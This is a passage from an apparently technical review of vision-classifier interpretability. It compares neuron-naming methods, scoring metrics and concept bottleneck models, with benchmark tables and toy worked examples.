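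Kopf and colleagues first tried CoSy on output neurons, where the correct name is the class name. Across four networks, correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested three naming methods on neurons just before the output layer in six networks. MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, little better than chance. CLIP-Dissect ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which picks the label that best separates the images that activate a neuron from the rest, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. MILAN's poor result may be partly due to the image generator, because names like "white areas" are hard to draw, though names that vague are also not much use to a reader.

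On this test, LINE's AUC exceeds that of the best earlier method by up to 0.15 on networks trained on ImageNet and by up to 0.05 on those trained on Places365. On average, the LLM wrote the winning name for 25% of neurons, and the other 75% kept an ImageNet class name.

The choice of vocabulary affects the comparison. Kopf and colleagues added the data set's class names to CLIP-Dissect's word list in the earlier benchmark, but Zaigrajew and colleagues left them out of the later one. CLIP-Dissect's AUC for ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 0.95 in the earlier benchmark and 0.87 in the later one, against 0.97 for LINE. The benchmarks used different neurons, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but LINE's lead would probably be smaller if CLIP-Dissect's list had included the class names.

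LINE also has an advantage because it searches for names whose generated pictures excite the neuron, which is what CoSy measures. Both also use the same image generator, but switching LINE to another lowered its average AUC only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the shared generator explains little of the lead. To rule out the first advantage, Zaigrajew and colleagues added a test without generated images. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, scores how well each photograph in a data set fits the name, and the test measures the correlation between these scores and the neuron's responses.

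The next table compares LINE with a version that skips the LLM and returns the best starting name, and with the best earlier method on each score.

| Network and training data | AUC: LINE | AUC: best starting name | AUC: best earlier method | Correlation: LINE | Correlation: best starting name | Correlation: best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
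| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3, unlabelled images | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.024 |

The loop improves on the starting names' AUC for every network, but it raises the correlation for three networks and lowers it for the other three. The correlations are also tiny compared with a perfect match of 1. SigLIP's scores are probably noisy, so even the right name might not get close to 1, but the same names look far better with an AUC of 0.97 than with a correlation of 0.08.

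### Why some scores miss a wrong name

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain why such scores can disagree. Two of them also worked on the label-free bottleneck model described earlier. Their example is a neuron that responds only to pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it responds to the dogs and the cat. The table gives three scores for each of four possible names.

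| Name | Share of the neuron's pictures that fit the name (recall) | Share of the name's pictures that activate the neuron (precision) | Overlap divided by union (IoU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron activates on pictures of pets. The name "animal" is too broad, but it scores as well as "pet" on recall, the share of activating pictures that fit the name. "Dog" is too narrow, but it scores as well as "pet" on precision, the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron. Only IoU, the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the neuron divided by the number that do either, is highest for "pet". A common check is to show people the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether the name fits, but this measures only recall, so "animal" would pass.

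Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any metric. Both start with the correct concept for a neuron and a list of which images contain it. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the labels to imitate a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, to imitate a name that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons, both real and simulated.

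Five of the 18 metrics they tried passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Both of CoSy's metrics failed the missing-labels test. With half of the labels removed, CoSy's form of AUC fell for only 53% of the real neurons and MAD for only 60%, compared with 94% for IoU and 99% for correlation.

The failures mostly involve rare concepts. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs includes 10 of dogs, and a neuron's response is 1 to every dog and 0 to everything else. With all the dogs labelled, the AUC is 1. If five of the labels are deleted, the neuron responds more strongly to the five labelled dogs than to 9,990 of the other 9,995 photographs, and equally to the five unlabelled dogs. The AUC falls only to 9,990 / 9,995, or 0.9995, although the labels now miss half of the dogs. MAD hardly changes either,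 because the labelled dogs still average 1 and the five unlabelled dogs barely affect the average of the rest, but IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

Tests with generated images favour neuron names that are too narrow. A set of generated poodles can show that a neuron responds to poodles, but not whether it also responds to spaniels. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying only on such tests.

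This applies to LINE twice, because LINE chooses names using a neuron's average response to generated pictures, and CoSy then scores those names using similar pictures. For one neuron in DINOv3, LINE returned "hen" where earlier methods returned "chicken", and Zaigrajew and colleagues count this as more precise. But if the neuron responds to all chickens and slightly more to hens, "hen" will score higher in LINE and still be too narrow. Testing the neuron on photographs of roosters would show whether "hen" is too narrow.

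A metric can pass both tests and still be unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each metric ranks correct names above incorrect ones for neurons whose function is known, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, compared with 0.76 for CoSy's form of AUC and 0.70 for MAD. Cosine similarity came second, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, so correlation seems the safest choice.

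### Whether generated images can replace photographs

LINE and CoSy both rely on a network responding to a generated picture of a dumbbell much as it does to a photograph of one. Kopf and colleagues checked this for 50 output neurons in each of four networks. The neurons tended to respond slightly more to generated pictures of their class than to photographs, but the responses overlapped heavily. This overlap is reassuring for ImageNet classes, which are mostly ordinary objects, but neuron names often describe textures, materials or parts.

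Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested 41 concepts of more varied kinds, including "striped", "leather" and "fin". For each concept, they computed a direction inside a network by subtracting the network's average response to other images from its average response to images of the concept. They did this once with photographs and once with generated images, then compared the two directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.54 for two of the image generators and 0.59 for the third, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The choice of generator made a large difference for some concepts, such as "cloister", where the similarity was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1.

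One reason is that generated images vary less than photographs. The average CLIP similarity between photographs of the same concept was 0.74, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 between generated images of the same concept. The similarity between generated images and photographs was 0.67 to 0.71, not much lower than between photographs. The generators therefore seem to produce reasonable examples of a concept but too narrow a range of them.

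The difference also affects explanations. Astolfi and colleagues used directions from real images and directions from generated images to score how important each concept was for a related class, such as "striped" for "zebra". The two scores differed by about 0.04 on average. Editing the concept out of the class photographs had a smaller effect, lowering the score based on real images by 0.031 on average and the score based on generated images by about half as much. A high score on a test like CoSy is therefore decent evidence that a neuron responds to typical pictures of a concept, but weaker evidence that it responds to the concept in ordinary photographs.

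Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested the names more directly by using an image editor to remove the named object from photographs. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the corresponding neurons' responses almost to zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the picture, and changes in image size could lower the response by themselves. Even a perfect edit would show only that the volcano drives the neuron's response, which leaves open whether the neuron affects the classifier's label.

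### Directions that have names from the start

Single neurons are often the wrong thing to name, since an attribute usually corresponds to a direction that mixes many of them. CRAFT, the method that traced the "shovel" error to ski pants, finds such directions by factorising a network's features. Let A be a table with one row for each location in each image and one column for each feature. The factorisation approximates it as

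A ≈ UWᵀ

where each column of W is a direction and each column of U records how strongly that direction is present at each location. Neither table may contain negative numbers. The computer learns both, so the directions come without names and a person has to interpret them afterwards.

LAD, the method of Akash and colleagues that prompts an LLM for 25 phrases per class, reverses the order. It replaces U with a table S whose values come from CLIP, and learns only W:

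A ≈ SWᵀ

To fill in S, LAD divides each image into a grid, typically of 7 × 7 cells. It draws a small red circle on one cell at a time and uses CLIP to compare each marked image with each phrase. CLIP tends to focus on what is inside a circle, so the comparisons give a rough map of where "pointy ears" or "green eyes" appear. Each phrase has its own column in S, and the matching column of W is that phrase's direction.

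Suppose a location scores 0.5 for "pointy ears" and 0 for "green eyes", and the classifier's features there are (1, 2). The direction for "pointy ears" must be (2, 4), because 0.5 × (2, 4) = (1, 2). If another location scores 0 for "pointy ears" and 0.25 for "green eyes", and has features (1, 0), the direction for "green eyes" is (4, 0). Real data has thousands of locations, and no single W fits them all exactly, so LAD finds the W that minimises the total squared error.

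To explain a new image, LAD keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the classifier's features. This step doesn't use CLIP, so the final strengths depend on what the classifier encodes, but the names still depend on CLIP's maps. If CLIP produces almost the same map for two phrases, the fit has little information to separate their directions. This could easily happen with a cat's ears and eyes, which are close together on a coarse grid.

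Akash and colleagues compared LAD with three methods that find unnamed directions: CRAFT, ICE and FACE. FACE also learns both tables, but adds a penalty when the rebuilt features lead to different predictions. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the top concepts are added back, and the deletion score measures how much it worsens as they are removed. Higher scores are better on both. The networks were a ResNet-34 for 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 for 364 Places365 classes.

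| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD is best on insertion and FACE on deletion. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction, including ones nobody could name, while LAD is limited to its 25 phrases. On photographs of the retina, LAD also led on deletion, with 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. Deletion has faults, which a later section covers, but on these numbers LAD loses little by being limited to phrases.

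### What the language anchor contributes

Akash and colleagues removed the link to language by letting the computer learn the strengths instead of fixing them with CLIP. The rebuilt features still produced the same predictions. On ImageNet, the insertion score fell from 0.973 to 0.942, but the deletion score fell much further, from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the fit toward directions that matter to the classifier.

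The drop is large, but FACE and CRAFT reach 0.939 and 0.808 on deletion without language, so language isn't necessary for a high score. The result shows that fixing S beats one way of learning it. A useful control would fix S with the maps for phrases about an unrelated class. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the benefit would come from fixed maps rather than from what the phrases mean.

Neither the insertion score nor the deletion score tests whether the names are correct. Swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after fitting W would leave every score unchanged, because the calculation uses only the directions. The evidence for the names is mostly visual. In the examples that Akash and colleagues show, "maple neck" highlights the neck of the guitar in every picture, while FACE's leading direction highlights a different part each time. Photographs in which people have outlined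 the parts would allow a proper test of the names.

Akash and colleagues also state that the fit suppresses concepts that don't match the classifier's features, leaving only those causally aligned with the decision. It's plausible that the fit suppresses mismatched concepts, but the remaining ones need not be causally aligned with the decision, because the fit ignores the class weights. The percentage beside each concept in LAD's output is that concept's share of the rebuilt features, not of the class score. In the toy classifier from the first section, z was [2, 1, 3] and the seeds had zero weight for "brambling". With one direction per entry, the seeds would account for 3/6, or 50%, of the rebuilt features and none of the class score.

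### Names for the units of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also produce unnamed directions, usually thousands of them. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapt a naming procedure from language-model research. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a VLM describe every cell. An LLM then receives the descriptions for five images that strongly activate a unit, together with the unit's activation in each cell, and names what the active cells have in common.

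An LLM receives the unit's name, along with descriptions of ten other images, five that strongly activate the unit and five random ones, and predicts the unit's activation in each cell. The name's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The name "water" scored 0.88 for one unit, and "branches" scored 0.66 for another.

Most units scored much lower. Chiaburu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and data set, and the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. All 27 autoencoders reconstructed the features well, accounting for at least 89% of the variation, so good reconstruction does not show that the units have clear names. The best of the three types of autoencoder had averages of 0.28 to 0.43, and the worst had averages of at most 0.16.

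It is hard to tell whether the units or the procedure caused the low scores. The LLM works from descriptions, so it can't name anything the VLM left out. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions, the score fell to about zero, which shows that the descriptions carry information. A larger LLM didn't help. The average score was 0.33 with a 26-billion-parameter model and 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the descriptions or the units themselves limit the scores.

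Names that are too broad can also score well, because half of the images used for the score activate the unit strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of sampling makes correlation fail the extra-labels test, although ordinary correlation passes. Chiaburu and colleagues report that most of the terms their LLM used were rather generic.

They also ran a small user study on the "water" and "branches" units. Participants inferred names from the images and predicted activations, and their scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with the LLM's. With only 14 images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Across the 27 combinations, the naming score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of how interpretable an autoencoder is, including how much the images that activate a unit resemble each other. Anyone who claims that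 a vision autoencoder has interpretable units should therefore say which measure they used, and ideally test the names as well.

### From named neurons to an explanation

Even a perfect name describes only what a unit responds to. Explaining a prediction also requires knowing whether the unit affected it. For example, a neuron correctly named "birdseed" doesn't explain a "brambling" label if its weight for that class is zero.

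The name may also be wrong for a particular image. A neuron that LINE named "weightlifting" responded strongly to pool tables. If that neuron contributed to a prediction for a photograph of a games room, an explanation that used its name would mention weightlifting even if the room had no weights.

*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a system that combines neuron names with a measure of influence. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. The system picks the ten neurons with the largest shares and names them with MILAN. It also divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and records the cells where each neuron's activation exceeds half of its maximum. GPT-4 then turns the names and positions into a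 short paragraph, without access to the image.

For a photograph that the classifier labelled "lakeside", the system's paragraph mentions water in the lower half, mountains in the upper half and walkways near the bottom. Ten people rated such paragraphs more convincing than NLX-GPT's explanations (3.07 against 2.25 on a five-point scale). There is also more reason to think the system's explanations are faithful, because its concept list comes from neurons that influenced the classifier's score. Wojciechowski and colleagues support this with masking tests, which a later section examines.

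The names are a weak point. In the CoSy benchmark, MILAN's average AUC for ResNet-18, the same type of network, was only 0.61. GPT-4 can also make a bad name sound sensible. For a picture labelled "volcano", one of the influential neurons apparently responds to gushing water, and GPT-4's paragraph adds that the water "could be interpreted as lava". GPT-4 was given only the class name and the list, so this remark is a guess about how the evidence might fit the label.

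The prompt encourages this kind of tidying by instructing GPT-4 to leave out detected objects that don't fit the class, such as animal heads for "dentist", and never to mention the omission. It makes an exception for indirect links such as a similar colour or texture. In the prompt's own example, the ten neurons behind a "lakeside" prediction include "Animal heads" and "Dogs and guinea pig". Either those names are wrong or the classifier relied on something strange, and a user would want to know in both cases. The same instruction would probably remove "ski pants" from an explanation of the "shovel" error, even if the neuron's name were correct and the neuron had caused the mistake.

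## Classifiers that decide through a list of concepts

Instead of naming the parts of a trained classifier, one can use a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which computes the class from concept scores alone. If the concept "ski pants" raises the logit for "shovel" in a CBM, anyone can see this in the calculation.

Early CBMs needed people to label training images for every concept. Label-free CBM, the design by Oikarinen and colleagues whose prompts and filters were described earlier, uses CLIP in place of these labels. It was the first CBM to work at the scale of ImageNet.

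### Training a label-free model

The method starts from a trained network, called the backbone, and keeps its encoder f fixed. It has four steps:

1. GPT-3 writes the concept bank, and the filters shorten it.
2. CLIP scores every training image against every concept, and f computes the feature vector z of every training image.
3. Each concept j gets a list of weights a_j, so that its score for an image is a_j · z. Training adjusts a_j until the score rises and falls with CLIP's score for the concept across the training images.
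4. A new final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

For each concept, the third step measures how well the new scores for all the training images match CLIP's scores for the same images. It shifts and rescales each list of scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Cubing turns 0.5 into 0.125 but 3 into 27, so the match depends mostly on the images where the concept is most clearly present or absent.

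The fourth step trains the final layer to minimise its error on the true labels plus a penalty on the size of its weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty's strength so that each class keeps 25 to 35 concepts. On ImageNet, this leaves 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million.

The resulting model scored 71.95% on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for the original ResNet-50. On CUB, the bird data set, it scored 74.31% against 76.70%. Some of the drop on ImageNet comes from the sparse final layer, since ResNet-50 with an equally sparse final layer and no concepts scored 74.35%.

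### Reading a prediction as a sum

Each class's logit is the sum of the concept scores, each multiplied by its weight for that class, plus a constant. The table shows an invented example with four concepts and constants of zero. The scores are rescaled to average 0 over the training images, so a negative score means the concept is less evident than usual.

| Concept | Score | Weight for brambling | Contribution | Weight for house finch | Contribution |
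| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| orange breast | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| red head | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| conical beak | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| seeds on the ground | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Logit | | | 2.5 | | 0.2 |

The model predicts "brambling", mainly because of the orange breast. The concept "red head" has a negative score and a negative weight, so its contribution is positive, and Oikarinen and colleagues would display it as "NOT red head". It adds only 0.4 to the brambling logit, but it accounts for 1.2 of the 2.3-point difference between the two birds' logits. An explanation that lists only contributions to the winning class would understate how much this concept affects the choice between the two birds.

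Because the sum is exact, a person can change one term and know how the result will change. In one example from Oikarinen and colleagues, their model labelled a strainer "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. The score for "a hat" was 2.70, and setting it to 0 produced the right label. They also edited weights by hand. To correct a grasshopper labelled "cricket", they raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and lowered it for crickets. Five such edits corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. They reported only edits that helped on those images, so this is weak evidence that editing improves accuracy, but it does show that the weights have the effects a reader would expect.

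An exact sum of concept contributions can still be too long to read. Without the sparsity penalty, the label-free model reached 74.09% on ImageNet, but the ten largest contributions explained almost none of a decision. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) tested whether the top concepts can summarise even sparse models. They kept only the five concepts with the largest weights for each bird species in CUB, which changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions. The top five concepts can therefore explain a model's decisions poorly even when its full calculation can be inspected.

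Limiting the final layer itself to about five concepts per class avoids this problem but lowers accuracy. In the same paper, that limit reduced the label-free model's accuracy on ImageNet to 60.30%.

### Other sources of concept scores

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which skips the third step and uses CLIP's similarity scores directly. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, and a smaller language model splits them into short phrases. A selection rule then favours phrases that match the images of few classes and that together cover the variety of the candidates. The final layer starts with larger weights between each class and the phrases written for it, which gives the classifier some useful information before it is trained on any images.

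This helps most when labelled images are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% over 11 data sets, compared with 51.69% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With all the training images, the linear classifier scored 87.38% and LaBo 85.72%. LaBo also sums the contributions of a very large number of phrases. In one bird example from Srivastava and colleagues, the top five phrases contributed about 0.02 each and the rest contributed 41.25 in total. The design works only with CLIP as its backbone, so it can't be fitted to an arbitrary classifier.

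VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text. As in the detector-based check described earlier, the detector searches each training image only for the phrases of that image's class, and draws a box around each match. Srivastava and colleagues keep boxes with a confidence above 0.15 and drop phrases that never get such a box. The concept layer learns to predict whether each remaining phrase has a box in the image. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept, which should discourage the layer from relying on the rest of the picture.

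With about five concepts per class, VLG-CBM scored 73.15% on ImageNet and 75.79% on CUB, compared with 60.30% and 53.51% for the label-free model. However, its labelling procedure has a flaw. Suppose "orange breast" is on the list for bramblings but not on the list for robins. The detector looks for it only in photographs of bramblings, so every robin counts as lacking an orange breast. The concept layer then learns to tell bramblings from robins, and the "orange breast" score is partly a score for "brambling". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. When they had the detector check every concept on every image, accuracy on CUB fell to about 69% at a similar level of sparsity.

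Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, find the concepts first and name them afterwards. They train a sparse autoencoder on the features of CLIP's image encoder, using about three million general web images. Each unit has a dictionary vector, the direction it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the features. They name the unit by choosing, from 20,000 common English words, the one whose text vector is closest to this dictionary vector. A sparse linear layer then predicts classes from the units, and the same units are used for every data set.

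With a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone, this model scored 72.9% on ImageNet, almost equal to the 73.3% of a linear classifier on the raw features. However, the units' names depend on the word list. Two units that responded to arch bridges and suspension bridges both got the name "bridges", and after Rao and colleagues removed that word from the list, the names became "prague" and "lisbon".

The concept names were good enough to help improve a model's accuracy on birds against unfamiliar backgrounds. Rao and colleagues trained a model on a version of Waterbirds in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. They limited it to five concepts per class, then kept only the concepts related to birds. Accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%, and accuracy on land birds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered both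 accuracies to below 29%.

### Concepts from the classifier's own units

Rao and colleagues' method needs CLIP as the backbone, because it names units by comparing them with CLIP's text vectors. De Santis and colleagues remove this restriction with M-CBM, which takes its concepts from whatever classifier it is rebuilding. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's features and discard units that hardly ever activate. For each remaining unit, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, and have it name what sets the first ten apart.

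GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, in grids of 25. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse final layer predicts the class. The new layer serves as the bottleneck instead of the units themselves, because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what it responds to. This method produced 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet, at about 16 cents per concept.

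To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues count the concepts needed to cover 95% of a class's total contributions, ignoring signs, and average this count over classes and images. In the invented table, the contributions to "brambling" total 2.5, and three concepts cover more than 95% of that. For "house finch" it takes all four, so the average is 3.5. The next table shows accuracy when this average is five. ISIC2018 contains close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes.

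| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked on every image | 69.12% | 64.55% | too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| Discover-then-name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |

M-CBM leads on all three, which De Santis and colleagues attribute to using concepts that the backbone had already learned. Label quality also matters. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, to label the concepts, accuracy fell only to 71.40% on CUB but to 56.76% on ImageNet, below the label-free model. The comparison doesn't include an LLM-written bank labeled by GPT-4.1 in the same way, which would help separate the effect of the concepts from that of the labels.

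The explanations can reveal cues that a list of typical features might omit. For a photograph labelled "bridegroom", the largest contribution, 4.07, came from "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", while "men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie" contributed 1.62. If the concept names are right, the model recognised the groom in this photograph mainly by the presence of a bride.

### Which model the explanation describes

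All of these methods produce a new classifier, and the sum of contributions explains that classifier's decisions. The explanation applies to the model in use only if the owner replaces the old classifier with the new one, which lowers accuracy by a few points.

The two models can be closely related. In Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM, each concept score is a weighted sum of the entries of z, and each logit is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Apart from constants and rescaling, the logit is therefore

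new logit_c = w′_c · z, where w′_c = Σ_j (weight of concept j for class c) × a_j

This has the same form as the original last layer, with w′_c in place of w_c, so the rebuilt model uses the same features as the original but weights them differently.

The weighting can change the explanation completely. In the toy classifier from the first section, z was [2, 1, 3], with the third entry standing for seeds. The weights were [2, 1, 0] for "brambling" and [1, 1, 0] for "house finch", so the orange plumage decided the label. Suppose the rebuilt model has weights [1, 1, 1] for "brambling" and the same weights for "house finch". Its logits are 6 and 3, so it also predicts "brambling", but the whole difference now comes from the seeds. "Seeds on the ground" would correctly explain the new model's prediction but not the old model's.

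Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, or even guarantee that the two models give the same labels. Models with accuracies of 76.13% and 71.95% could disagree on anywhere from about 4% to 52% of the images. De Santis and colleagues ask whether their models can serve as interpretable approximations of the originals, but they compare only overall accuracy, not predictions on individual images.

Training also makes the new model differ from the old classifier. Its final layer learns from the true labels rather than the old classifier's outputs, so wherever the old classifier gets a training image wrong, training pushes the new model towards a different answer. For example, if the new model correctly labels the jay that the old classifier called a "little blue heron", its contributions explain why the bird is a jay, which doesn't help someone investigating the error. Training the final layer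 on the old classifier's outputs would bring the models closer, as it did for the CLIP-free method described earlier. M-CBM uses the old classifier's own units, which probably makes the two models more likely to share evidence, but doesn't determine the weights that the final layer gives to that evidence.

### The step that stays closed

Unlike the earlier methods, CBMs guarantee by construction that the class depends only on the concept scores, and one can calculate the size of each score's contribution by arithmetic. With an ordinary classifier, one has to estimate how the class depends on concepts through gradients or experiments.

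The guarantee covers only the scores, though, not the attributes they are named after. The model chose "brambling" because "orange breast" scored 2.0 and had a weight of 0.9, but the 2.0 comes from the same deep network as before and is no easier to explain. As with the aligners described earlier, the score may track something that often accompanies the attribute, such as seeds on the ground. The first row of the table would then have the wrong name, even though every number in the table would still be correct.

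Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that the network before the bottleneck is still mostly a black box and that wrong concept scores cause some of their model's errors. De Santis and colleagues say that there is still no systematic way to check whether a CBM has learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM often predict labels well from inaccurate concepts. The next section examines this finding.

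Faults in the backbone can also pass through the bottleneck. Srivastava and colleagues tested VLG-CBM on the Waterbirds photographs, which place the CUB birds on new backgrounds. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.70% to 69.83%, and VLG-CBM's fell from 75.79% to the same figure. The researchers take this as a sign that the rebuilt model generalises as well as the original. It is also a sign that naming the concepts did not make the model less sensitive to the background.

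*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that uses captions instead of concept scores as the readable middle step. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, usually five, with any class names replaced by neutral words such as "the object". A text classifier then predicts the label from the captions alone. A person can compare each caption with the photograph, which is easier than judging whether a concept score of 2.0 is too high.

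But the second step uses a neural text classifier, RoBERTa, instead of a short sum, so Cagliyan and colleagues have to find out which phrases mattered by deleting each phrase and measuring how far the logit falls. They build each class's list of important phrases only from training images that the model classified correctly, so a phrase that mainly causes mistakes may never appear on the list.

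## Whether concept scores mean what their names say

A CBM's accuracy may not be good evidence that its concept scores mean what their names say. An experiment on CLIP had already cast doubt on this kind of inference in 2023. At the time, people often tried to improve CLIP's classifications by adding LLM-written descriptions to the class names. With this method, CLIP compares a photograph with several longer texts, such as "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", instead of "a photo of a waffle", and the similarities are averaged. With a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, this raised average accuracy over eight data sets from 57.34% to 58.56%.

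*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". This method, WaffleCLIP, had an average accuracy of 58.57%. With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions did better than WaffleCLIP by only 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

Roth and colleagues think most of the gain comes from averaging over many wordings, which gives a steadier text vector for each class. Two further tests support this. When they gave every class the same random selection of real descriptions, average accuracy was still 58.16%, although the descriptions no longer distinguished the classes. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description for each class instead of the average.

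However, every prompt also included the class name, which probably contributed most to the results. A CBM's last layer receives only the concept scores, so one might expect meaningless concepts to harm its predictions more.

### Random concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving each concept random weights on the classifier's features and training only the last layer. As they added random concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Concept bottleneck models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. The results were similar on three other data sets, including CUB, a set of bird photographs.

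Random concepts work because the last layer can undo the mixing. In the toy classifier from the first section, z was [2, 1, 3], and the weights were [2, 1, 0] for "brambling" and [1, 1, 0] for "house finch". Suppose someone picks three arbitrary lists of weights and gives them arbitrary names:

| Name | Weights | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| long tail | [1, 1, 0] | 3 |
| webbed feet | [1, 0, 1] | 5 |
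| snow | [0, 1, 1] | 4 |

A last layer that computes 1.5 × "long tail" + 0.5 × "webbed feet" − 0.5 × "snow" gives 4.5 + 2.5 − 2 = 5, the original brambling logit. The result matches the original logit for every z. The house finch logit is the "long tail" score, 3. The new model therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, and its explanation for the brambling is mainly the long tail.

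Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case for features that vary in only m independent directions, even if z has many more entries:

1. Every feature vector is a mixture of the m directions, so z = Us, where the columns of U are the directions and s lists how much of each is present.
2. With K random concepts, the scores are Pz = (PU)s, where P holds the random weights.
3. If K is at least m, there are at least as many equations as unknowns. Random weights almost certainly make enough of the equations independent, so one can solve for s exactly.
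4. Multiplying s by U gives back z, and the original class weights then give the original logits.

If the scores are weighted sums, as in the toy case, each step multiplies by a fixed table of numbers. The steps then combine into a single table, which is an ordinary linear last layer. Srivastava and colleagues had already shown that random concepts lose nothing as their number approaches the number of features. The newer proof lowers the required number to m, which may be far smaller.

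Real features probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. If so, the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of the number of entries in z. The last layer may have to be nonlinear to recover everything.

The proof shows that a last layer could undo the mixing, but CBMs with real concepts don't necessarily all work this way. Undoing the mixing also tends to take many concepts at once. A last layer limited to about five concepts per class is much less able to do this, which is a good reason to prefer very sparse models. But accuracy alone can't show whether a given model is using its concepts or decoding them.

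### A test with known concepts

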